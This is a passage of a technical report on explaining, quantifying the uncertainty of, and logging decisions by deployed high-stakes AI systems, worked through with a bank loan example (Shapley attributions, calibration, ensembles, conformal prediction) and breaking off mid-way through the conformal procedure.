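# Real-time explanation, uncertainty quantification and audit trails in deployed high-stakes AI

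## What a deployed high-stakes system must report about its decisions

Banks, hospitals, carmakers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, what a scan shows or when a car should brake. Many of these systems are high-stakes, meaning their errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety, finances, liberty or rights. Engineers and regulators have developed three ways to check such a system while it is in use: explaining individual outputs, estimating how likely an output is to be wrong, and keeping records that let someone later reconstruct what happened.

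Suppose a bank's model estimates a 50% chance that a loan applicant will default (fail to repay), compared with an average of 10% among the bank's applicants, and the loan officer refuses the loan. The applicant needs an explanation of why the score was so high, and the officer needs an uncertainty estimate to judge how far to trust it. The bank needs an audit trail so that it can reconstruct the decision if a regulator or court asks about it a year later.

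A model can still cause harm when an officer takes part in the decision. In its April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, OMB, the White House budget office, calls a system "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A system can qualify with or without human oversight.

### Three questions about one score

A runtime explanation is an account of why a system gave one particular output, given with the output or soon enough afterwards for someone to act on it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) calls an account of the model's behaviour on one specific input "local" and an account of the model as a whole "global". If an applicant's score is 40 percentage points above the average, the explanation has to account for that difference. For example, a missed payment might have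 added 25 points and a short time in the current job another 20, while a good salary took 5 away. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, produce this kind of division.

Institutions define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there. It notes that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round.

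A predicted 50% chance of default already expresses uncertainty, but the number itself can be wrong. Scores are well calibrated when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about half of all applicants with a 50% score should go on to default. The model may also have been trained on very few applicants like this one, say a self-employed translator with clients abroad, which makes its estimate less reliable. Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, or give a range of answers likely to contain the true one. A single loan can't show whether the estimate was good, because a 50% forecast is compatible with both repayment and default.

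To answer questions about a decision a year later, the bank needs an audit record, a stored entry describing that decision, its inputs and its circumstances. These records, kept in order, form the audit trail. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a record that holds an identifier for the input, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final routing of the case. The record needs the threshold because the score alone does not show which policy the bank applied. The bank refuses an applicant with a 50% risk if it turns down everyone above 40%, but sends the same applicant to a senior officer if it refers everyone between 30% and 60%.

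*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail that, besides covering individual decisions, links each technical change to the people who approved it and to any waivers they granted. The trail is tamper-evident, meaning a reviewer can detect later alterations.

### Who asks, and how soon

The loan officer has the least time. An explanation or a warning about a doubtful score has to appear with the score, within seconds or at most minutes, or the decision goes ahead without it. The officer needs it to decide when to rely on the model. A person's needs can also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor with a tool that assesses patients' risks. The doctor wants an overview of the tool when first introduced to it, and wants the reasoning behind a patient's risk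 assessment when treating that patient.

An applicant can wait some days for an explanation, but not past the deadline for an appeal. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people whom algorithmic decisions could affect, treats enabling them to contest a decision as one purpose of an explanation. A complete technical account may be useless for this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may help a layperson more to learn what would have changed the outcome, for example that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

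Developers look at many decisions together, over days or weeks, to find where the model goes wrong and whether incoming applications have begun to differ from those it was trained on. Regulators and auditors review the system later still. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) groups them with judges because all three usually evaluate a system after the fact. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that explanations of single decisions matter mostly to customers, while developers, validators and regulators care more about the model's overall behaviour. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how, once a system leaves development, the people asking about it come to include managers, customers, affected people, regulators and auditors as well as the engineers who built it.

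Investigators start only after something has gone wrong, so they depend almost entirely on what the system stored. Ojewale and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint reaches the risk department months later. The department needs to know which version of the model gave the advice, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved them. In the other, a hospital notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, many of them from visits where an AI tool had drafted the notes. Its safety team needs the version and settings for each visit, and also how often clinicians accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. Ojewale and colleagues write that organisations often cannot establish even which version was live.

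Nobody can read an explanation in the half second before a car brakes, so an account of why it braked is useful mainly to people who see it afterwards. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard with separate transparency scales for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The scale for a robot's users starts with a manual, followed by an interactive simulation, then a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and then one that answers "what would you do if …?" The scale for accident investigators starts with a device that records the scene, followed by a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements. The next levels are a log of the robot's high-level decisions and then a log of the reasons for them, and the top level is a set of tools for visualising the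 log.

### How the answers depend on one another

At the level where the robot logs its reasons, the explanation and the record are the same thing. The loan example shows why they should be. If the bank gave the applicant an explanation but kept no copy, nobody could check what it said when the applicant disputed it a year later. The bank could generate a new explanation, but it may have updated the model since then. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined this problem in anomaly detection systems. It found that explanations carried over from an older model were consistently less faithful to current decisions than fresh ones, meaning that they were worse at reflecting what actually produced the output. The applicant should face the reverse problem, because an explanation generated from today's model would describe that model rather than the one that refused the loan.

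So the record has to identify the model by more than its product name. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) points out that two requests under the same product name may run on a frozen version or on an alias that the supplier moves to newer versions. During an outage, a fallback may send the request to a different model. The risk is greater when the provider that supplies the system is a separate organization from the deployer that uses it, because the provider may change the model without the deployer noticing. The term "new version" is also vague for models that update automatically as data arrive, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say regulators would need to specify what counts as a change.

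A replay proves little unless the record includes the model version. The bank may run the old application through its current model and get 35% instead of 50%. Either the model has changed or someone has altered the stored inputs, and the bank cannot tell which from the record. Language models can also give different outputs for the same input, because they choose words partly at random. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that trade securities, lists the model version and configuration among the things a firm must record, so that a reviewer can trace a divergent replay to its cause.

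A stored explanation can still be false. The group drafting P7001 debated whether a system should supply interpretations at all or only logs, because a system-generated interpretation can introduce its own errors. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about a trading system much as an auditor would, with the system's own reasoning lowest, internal logs above it, and confirmation from an exchange or broker highest. In their fictional example, the system reports holding 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. For the bank, the equivalent of the broker's statement would be the credit file as it stood on the day of the decision. If the explanation cites a missed payment, that file should contain one.

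Estimates of uncertainty depend on records even more directly. To check whether the predicted outcome occurs in about half of the cases scored at 50%, the bank has to keep its scores and compare them with what borrowers later did. It never learns what the applicants it refused would have done, so the check covers only some of the people the model scores. An explanation can also mislead when the score's reliability is unknown, because the division of the 40 points looks equally exact whether thousands of similar cases support the 50% or almost none do.

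### Stages of adoption

Governments already classify AI systems by life-cycle stage. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists four stages: pre-deployment (development and purchase), pilot, deployed and retired. A British template, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format* (2022), lists six, with three before the pilot: idea, design, development, beta or pilot, production and retirement.

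These scales describe whole systems, and a practice within a system can lag far behind the system itself. A credit model may score every application a bank receives while its uncertainty estimate exists only in a research notebook. OMB's inventory form has fields, for high-impact systems in full use, on testing, independent review, monitoring, staff training and appeals. It has no fields on whether the system explains individual outputs, states its uncertainty or logs its decisions. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) comes closer to covering these practices. Its worked example, in which a fictional council allocates about 3,000 school places a year, lists the model version and describes the explanation that the case officer receives.

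Explanation, uncertainty estimates and audit trails therefore need a scale of their own, with a test for each stage.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that counts | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | Someone has proved a property of the method or tested it on stored data | A published proof or test that names its data and models | A proposal without a test |
| Available tool | Others can obtain the method and run it | Released software or a product with documentation | Download figures as a sign of use in decisions |
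| Pilot | An organisation applies it to real cases, on a limited scale and for a limited time | A named user, a start date and a stated scope | An announcement of plans |
| Routine use | It is part of ordinary work on real decisions | Usage data, inspections or direct observation | A vendor's claim, or permission to use it |

The last row is stricter than OMB's definition, which counts a system as operational if an agency is actively authorising or using it. An explanation screen that nobody opens would meet that definition. Public registers also give an incomplete view of pilots. Under the British guidance, public bodies should publish a record once they pilot or deploy a tool, but the public repository is limited to tools in production.

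Whether a rule requires a practice is separate from how widely firms have adopted it. A law can require explanations that few firms yet provide, and firms may log every decision for their own purposes even where no law requires it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs give the firmest statements about these methods, but only under their assumptions. For example, a guarantee that a method errs in at most one case in ten may assume that next year's applicants resemble last year's. If a recession makes them differ, the guarantee may no longer hold. Tests on models measure what happens on actual data, but only for the data and models tested. Explanations are also hard to evaluate because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe, there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

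Experiments with people can show whether an explanation or a confidence figure changes decisions and whether it improves them. However, participants often work on short tasks where a wrong answer does no serious harm, such as causing someone to lose their home. Legal texts establish what an organisation must do, but not whether it complies.

Surveys and interviews record what people say about their work, so the results depend heavily on who is asked. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Their main group consisted of some thirty people who described how their organisations had used explanations, and about a third of this group were executives. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Interviews with such a group can reveal uses and obstacles that outsiders might not guess,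 but they are a poor guide to how common these are among banks or hospitals in general.

Observing systems in use gives the most direct evidence of how they perform, but the data can mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. US crash reports count incidents without the distance driven, so a company may report more crashes because its cars cover more miles. California's reports on when test vehicles left automated mode are hard to compare because companies chose different roads and conditions. Likewise, comparing complaints against two lenders means little without knowing how many applications each handled. The operator usually has the best data but also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues think openness about methods and independent replication can reduce this conflict but not remove it.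 They also warn that information not collected from the start may be impossible to recover.

Investigations and court cases provide the most detail about single events, because investigators may be able to compel people to hand over records and answer questions. But they cover only failures that someone noticed and thought worth pursuing. An inquiry into one wrongful refusal can establish that the bank had lost the model version, but not how many other banks keep theirs.

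## How explanations of single decisions are computed, and what is proved about them

The loan applicant's estimated risk of default was 50%, compared with an average of 10%. Feature attribution methods explain this difference of 40 percentage points by dividing it among the model's inputs. For simplicity, suppose the bank's model has only three inputs: the debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income), missed payments, and the age of the applicant's oldest account.

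### Dividing the 40 points

With no inputs known, the prediction is the average, 10%. Knowing the debt ratio alone raises it to 20%, missed payments alone to 25%, and account age alone to 12%. The debt ratio and missed payments together give 45%, the debt ratio and account age give 23%, missed payments and account age give 28%, and all three give 50%.

The amount the debt ratio adds to the prediction depends on the order in which the inputs become known. It adds 10 percentage points if it comes first, but 20 if missed payments are already known, because the prediction then goes from 25% to 45%. The order matters because, in this model, high debt has a larger effect for someone who has also missed payments. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* describes how SHAP, the best-known attribution method, handles this by averaging each input's effect over all possible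 orders.

| Order of arrival | Debt ratio adds | Missed payments add | Account age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, missed payments, account age | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Debt ratio, account age, missed payments | 10 | 27 | 3 |
| Missed payments, debt ratio, account age | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Missed payments, account age, debt ratio | 22 | 15 | 3 |
| Account age, debt ratio, missed payments | 11 | 27 | 2 |
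| Account age, missed payments, debt ratio | 22 | 16 | 2 |
| **Average** | **15.8** | **20.8** | **3.3** |

The averages, which add up to 40 before rounding, are the Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. As a formula, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

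Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v(S)*, the value function, is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when input *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. For the debt ratio, the formula gives 10/3 + 20/6 + 11/6 + 22/3, or about 15.8.

A lender can turn the shares into reason codes, which are short standard statements of the main reasons for a refusal. Refused applicants receive these statements, and some laws require them. Software sorts the inputs that raised the risk by share and prints a prepared phrase for each of the largest. This applicant's letter would cite missed payments first and a high debt ratio second, and might omit account age.

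The letter no longer shows that the two main reasons reinforce each other. The shares are also easy to misread. A share of 20.8 points for missed payments does not mean that the same applicant with a clean record would have scored 29.2%, because none of the eight predictions is for such an applicant. Even the 23% prediction for debt ratio and account age is an average over many payment histories, some with missed payments.

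The case for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem, for which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) supplies full proofs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that together single them out:

- The shares add up to the whole difference (efficiency, also called completeness).
- Two inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares (symmetry).
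- An input that never adds anything gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs (additivity).

The eight predictions are inputs to the theorem, which covers only how to divide them. A different value function produces different Shapley values, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Much of the later criticism concerns the choice of value function.

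### Getting an explanation in time

The number of subsets doubles with every input, so three inputs require eight predictions, twenty require about a million, and thirty require about a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that is fast for every model is very unlikely to exist.

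Each of these predictions can take many runs of the model. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. One set of experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sampled subsets and 100 background cases, which can require up to 50,000 model runs for one explanation.

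TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without going through every subset of inputs. It works on models built from decision trees, which are common for tabular data such as loan applications. A tree at most five questions deep has at most 32 end points, and each end point depends on at most five inputs. At most 32 subsets of those inputs therefore matter for each end point, even if the whole model has 200 inputs. Because Shapley values are additive, the software can then sum each input's shares from the separate trees.

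NVIDIA, which sells graphics processors, timed TreeSHAP on more than 30,000 people's records, using a model of over a thousand trees. The job took 64 seconds on a laptop processor, or about 2 milliseconds per person. On a graphics processor, with a separately trained model, it took 1.56 seconds. The laptop processor was already fast enough for a loan desk. However, these times come from a large batch, and a single request may take longer than the per-person average.

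KernelSHAP works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It uses regression to find the shares that best reproduce the predictions for partial sets of inputs while adding up to the total, which is 40 points in the loan example. The debt ratio adds 10 points when it comes first and 22 when it comes last, an average of 16. The corresponding averages are 21 for missed payments and 3.5 for account age. These sum to 40.5, half a point too much, so the regression subtracts a sixth of a point from each. The results, which round to 15.8, 20.8 and 3.3, are exactly the Shapley values.

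With more inputs, the software fits the regression to a sample of subsets, giving the most weight to very small and very large ones. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) names two weaknesses of this approach: users cannot tell in advance how many subsets are enough, and the estimates are statistically biased, which a later version of the method corrects.

FastSHAP does the heavy computation in advance. It first trains a neural network to approximate the model's output when inputs are missing, then trains a second network to predict the shares. Explaining a case takes a single pass through the second network, followed by a correction that divides any remaining difference equally among the shares so that they add up to the right total. Napolitano and Cagliero describe the time per case as typically negligible.

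However, both networks are trained for one version of the model, so the bank has to train them again whenever it retrains the model. This is a serious burden in fields such as intrusion detection, where models change often. LightningSHAP merges the two networks, and in Napolitano and Cagliero's tests on medium and large tables it was 25 to 60% faster, including training time. With either method, a network predicts the shares, so the bank should check a sample against exact values.

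Gradient methods suit neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and the software that trains a network already computes it. A single gradient describes only tiny changes around the applicant's values. Integrated gradients averages each input's gradient along a straight line from baseline values to the applicant's values, then multiplies that average by the input's total change. The resulting shares, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the applicant.

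Basaran and Dressler, in *XAI-on-RAN*, compared explanation methods on a mobile network, where a model predicted the download speed of a phone mounted on a robot. The prediction alone took about 5 ms. Integrated gradients with five steps added 2.8 ms, which kept the whole cycle under 10 ms. Reading the model's attention weights, which show the parts of the input it weighted most, added 0.6 ms but was less faithful to the model. SHAP with 16 samples would have added about 15 ms, based on an offline measurement, and its values still varied from run to run.

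| Method | Works with | Cost depends mainly on | Measured time per explanation | Source of timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Decision trees | Number and size of trees | About 2 ms on a laptop processor, batch average | NVIDIA |
| Sampling, as in KernelSHAP | Any model | Number of subsets sampled | About 15 ms for 16 samples | Basaran and Dressler |
| Integrated gradients | Neural networks | Number of steps | 2.8 ms for five steps | Basaran and Dressler |
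| FastSHAP | Any model | Training beforehand | "Typically negligible" after training | Napolitano and Cagliero |

These times show that a few milliseconds can be enough to compute an explanation, at least for small networks and tree models. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and hardware differ.

Many explanations do not have to be that fast. A bank can compute the reasons for a day's refusals overnight, before the letters go out. Basaran and Dressler recommend SHAP for offline audits. Computing explanations after the decision requires the stored inputs and the exact model version. A bank can also compute them in advance, for example for existing customers with pre-approved credit limits, but they become outdated when the customer's data or the model changes.

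### Counterfactuals and models readable by design

The applicant may care less about the shares than about what would have reversed the decision. A counterfactual explanation shows an altered application that the model would have accepted. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines the term strictly as the closest input that receives a different decision.

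Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose risk is above 40%. The software changes the debt ratio, runs the model again and finds that the risk falls to 39% when the ratio drops from 45% to 38%. This is a fact about the model, unlike the misreading of the 20.8 points, and anyone with access to the same version can check it.

Finding the closest change is harder. The software needs a measure of distance that can compare a lower debt ratio with an older account, and different measures can lead to different advice. Several changes may be equally close, and Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods do not guarantee finding the closest one. The change also has to be possible for the applicant, who can pay off debt but cannot quickly make an account older.

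Some models need no separate explainer. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues define interpretable models as those whose decision logic is explicit by design and simple enough for people to follow. A scorecard, for example, adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each answer on an application, and the total determines the decision. An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input, so a debt ratio of 60% can count far more than twice as much as one of 30%. In both, the calculation itself is the explanation, so explaining a decision takes almost no extra time.

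This readability limits what the model can represent. In the loan example, the debt ratio added 10 points alone but 20 after missed payments. A purely additive model has only one value for a given debt ratio, so it cannot represent that difference unless its designers add a separate term for the combination. Adding many such terms makes the model hard to read again. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known interpretable equivalent. A readable version is realistic for a loan model with a few dozen inputs, and the bank should at least compare its accuracy with that of a model that needs TreeSHAP before adopting the latter.

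### How the baseline changes the answer

Identifying the main reasons for a refusal requires a point of comparison, even when the model is readable. In a linear model, where each input has a fixed weight, an input's Shapley value is that weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each percentage point of debt ratio adds half a point of risk, and the applicant's ratio is 50%. If the average applicant has a ratio of 30%, the Shapley value is 10 points. If the bank compares the applicant with approved borrowers, who average 20%, it is 15 points. If the bank uses refused applicants, who average 56%, it is minus 3 points, so the debt ratio counts in the applicant's favour.

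The model and the applicant are the same in all three cases, but the shares differ because each case uses a different baseline for comparison. Approved borrowers seem the most natural comparison for a refusal letter. The choice is easy to overlook because software usually has a default. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* describes the typical baseline as the mean prediction over the dataset.

Correlated inputs create a further choice. For example, a model might use only missed payments, predicting 50% for applicants who have them and 10% for those who don't. Half of all applicants have missed payments, and the same half have new accounts. The average prediction is 30%, so for an applicant with missed payments there are 20 points to divide between the two inputs.

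The marginal (or "interventional") variant of SHAP fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones. It gives all 20 points to missed payments and none to account age. The conditional variant fills in unknown inputs based on the known ones. Since a new account now implies missed payments, it gives each input 10 points, although the model never uses account age. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, only the marginal variant guarantees that an unused input gets zero points. This requires running the model on combinations of inputs that may not exist, in this case an applicant with a new account and no missed payments.

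Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two variants agree only when the inputs are independent, which income and debt rarely are. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who reports shares should report those assumptions too. The bank therefore needs to store the baseline and the variant with the explanation. Otherwise, a reviewer could run the same model on the same inputs a year later and get different reasons.

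Correlation also makes rankings unstable when a bank retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated, interchangeable inputs can simultaneously reflect the model it explains, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair in order. In their credit example, if the model is retrained 20 times on the same data, income could rank first about half the time and the debt ratio the rest.

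The theorem concerns an input's average importance over many cases, so it does not prove that one applicant's letter would change, although the paper draws that conclusion. The paper recommends averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. The average is a more stable description of the data, but it no longer describes the particular model used to refuse the applicant.

### What the shares cannot reveal

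Even if the bank has fixed its baseline and computed the shares exactly, the applicant cannot in general tell from them whether paying off debt would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the whole difference, and linear if, in a model without interactions, each input's share depends only on its own term.

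A model that predicts risk from debt ratio alone shows the problem. Its average prediction is 10%, and it predicts 50% for an applicant whose debt ratio is 45%. Under completeness, debt ratio gets the whole 40-point difference as its share. The share would be the same whether predicted risk rises or falls as the ratio increases past 45%, so it doesn't show whether a higher or lower ratio would reduce the applicant's predicted risk.

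The full result extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any value of the share, there is a model that has both. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it far away, where it still affects the baseline and therefore the share. As a result, no rule that uses only the shares is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether more debt raises or lowers the risk in a model. The same applies to detecting whether the model responds to an input at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

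The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which include ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It describes the worst case, so it does not imply that the shares mislead in most cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In one very simple family of curves, the share had the wrong sign in between a quarter and half of cases. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all of these questions. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

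They recommend testing whether the output depends on an input by repeatedly changing the input slightly and rerunning the model. For ten inputs together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. By the same formula, a single input needs only about five runs. At 5 ms per run, 20,000 consecutive runs would take 100 seconds, which is too slow for an explanation on a loan officer's screen but fast enough for one sent by letter.

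Günther and colleagues reach a similar limit in a different way. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction already shows. SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited size, but becomes informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but become informative once the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change with the inputs. Without further knowledge of the model, a counterfactual is guaranteed to hold only for the altered application it describes, so an applicant who lowers their debt ratio further than it suggests has no guarantee of approval.

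These results are a reason to prefer readable models, and they also suggest an easy improvement to other models. A bank can build its model so that a lower debt ratio never raises the estimated risk, and tell applicants so. This gives them information that no set of shares can provide.

### When an irrelevant input ranks first

The bank's reason codes depend on the ranking of the shares, and the harshest critics of Shapley values attack that ranking. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a strict logical definition of relevance. They consider sets of inputs that, when held at their actual values, guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs take. No input can be removed from such a set without losing the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets.

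A small example in Létoffé and colleagues' paper shows how the two ideas can differ. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant.

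The average output is 0.75 when neither input is known. Learning the first input raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the second input is learned first, the average rises to 1.25, and learning the first input then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The two effects cancel, so the only input that matters gets a share of zero, while the irrelevant one gets 0.25.

The calculation is exact and the inputs are independent, so neither sampling error nor correlation between the inputs can be the cause. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

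Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases. In 1.9%, an irrelevant input ranked first in at least one case. Counting individual cases instead of functions, an irrelevant input ranked first in 1,664 of roughly one million, or 0.16%. These percentages do not estimate how often a bank's letter would name the wrong reason, because the study covered every mathematically possible function of this kind and treated every combination of inputs as equally likely.

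*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that relevance and attribution measure different things. It argues that giving a decisive input a Shapley value of zero is misleading under any sensible interpretation of those values.

The defence is right about the mathematics. In the two-input example, zero correctly describes how learning the first input changes the average prediction across both orders. But an applicant who reads the reason code "missed payments" will think that missed payments mattered to the refusal, and the efficiency and symmetry properties do not ensure that they did.

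The critics have since moved towards repairing Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argue against abandoning them. Létoffé and colleagues blame the usual value function, the average prediction, and replace it with one based on whether a set of inputs guarantees the output. For instance, a set could count as 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. In the two-input example, the first input would then get the whole share and the second none. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports that modifying existing software to use a new definition hardly affects its speed.

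This repair uses values of 0 and 1, so the shares add up to 1 instead of the applicant's 40 percentage points of extra risk. That may be enough for a lender that only needs to rank its reasons, but a loan officer who wants to know where the extra risk came from would still need the original shares.

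## How uncertainty is quantified, and what the guarantees cover

Shapley values divide a loan applicant's 50% risk of default into shares for each input, but they don't show whether thousands of similar loans support that figure or almost none do. Even with thousands, some uncertainty would remain, because half of those borrowers defaulted for reasons that no application form shows, such as later losing a job.

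Statisticians call such noise in the world aleatoric uncertainty. A shortage of similar cases leads to epistemic uncertainty, which *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes as gaps in knowledge that more information or better methods could in principle fill. Two more years of accounts may be enough for the loan officer to decide on a self-employed translator, but they won't help with applicants whose repayments depend on next year's job market. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also move. If the bank began collecting data on employers' finances, some of what had looked like noise would become predictable.

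### Calibration and how to repair it

The usual measure of how far a model's probabilities depart from observed frequencies is the expected calibration error. The bank sorts past loans into groups by predicted risk, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual default rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed rate}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\bigr|$$

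Here *N* is the number of loans and *n_b* the number in group *b*. Suppose 800 of 1,000 loans had an average predicted risk of 5%, and 6% of them defaulted. The other 200 had an average predicted risk of 30%, and 40% defaulted. The error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percentage points. For models that choose among many answers, the usual version of this measure compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right.

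A low figure is easy to overrate. In this example, it hides a 10-point gap among the riskiest borrowers, who matter most to the bank. The figure also depends on how the bank groups borrowers, because errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out. A model that gives every applicant the bank's 10% average has an error of zero, even though it cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one.

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for an overconfident neural network. The network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each outcome. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T* before this step:

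$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_y/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

If the logits are 2.2 for default and 0 for repayment, the predicted risk of default is 90%. Dividing the logits by *T* = 2 gives 1.1 and 0, which lowers the predicted risk to 75%. Engineers choose *T* by trying values on cases the model has not trained on and keeping the one that gives the actual outcomes the highest probability. The adjustment leaves the model unchanged and takes almost no computing time.

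With two outcomes, temperature scaling cannot change a score of 50%, because the two logits are equal. If only 35% of applicants with a 50% score actually default, the bank needs another method. Platt scaling rescales the logit and also adds a constant, so it can change a 50% score. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises.

If the model ranks two applicants in the wrong order, none of these methods can correct it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that can decline to answer, shows that order-preserving adjustments leave ranking errors unchanged.

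### Asking several models

A single calibrated probability still mixes noise with lack of knowledge, and an ensemble helps to separate them. Engineers train several models for the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different resample of the data, and run them all on each new case. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread shows how much that prediction depends on the starting point or resample used in training.

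Suppose the bank trains five models. For one applicant they predict 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52%, and for another 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80%. Both averages are 50%, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.6 points for the first applicant and 24 for the second. When the models agree on 50%, the data probably support that figure and the remaining uncertainty is mostly noise. When they disagree as much as they do for the second applicant, the data are insufficient to support a single figure, and the officer has reason to ask for more documents.

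Agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all five are trained on the same bank's records and can make the same error.

Training and running five models also takes about five times as much computation as using one. This hardly matters for small tree models, but it does for large neural networks. Monte Carlo dropout reduces the computation by training one network and running it several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. Rabanser proposes comparing versions of a model saved during a single training run. However, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which such methods did not consistently beat the plain confidence of a single network.

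### Prediction sets for the loan

Unlike calibration and ensembles, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee for the next case. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the 1990s. It turns a model's scores into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The share of cases in which the set contains the true answer is called coverage.

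The most common variant, split conformal prediction, works for the loan as follows, with a target coverage of 90%:

1. The bank sets aside 99 past loans with known outcomes that played no part in training the model.
2. For each loan it takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened and subtracts it from 1. A borrower with a predicted risk of 10% who repaid scores 0.10. A borrower with the same predicted risk who defaulted scores 0.90.
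3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. The position is 90% of 99 + 1. Suppose this score is 0.72.
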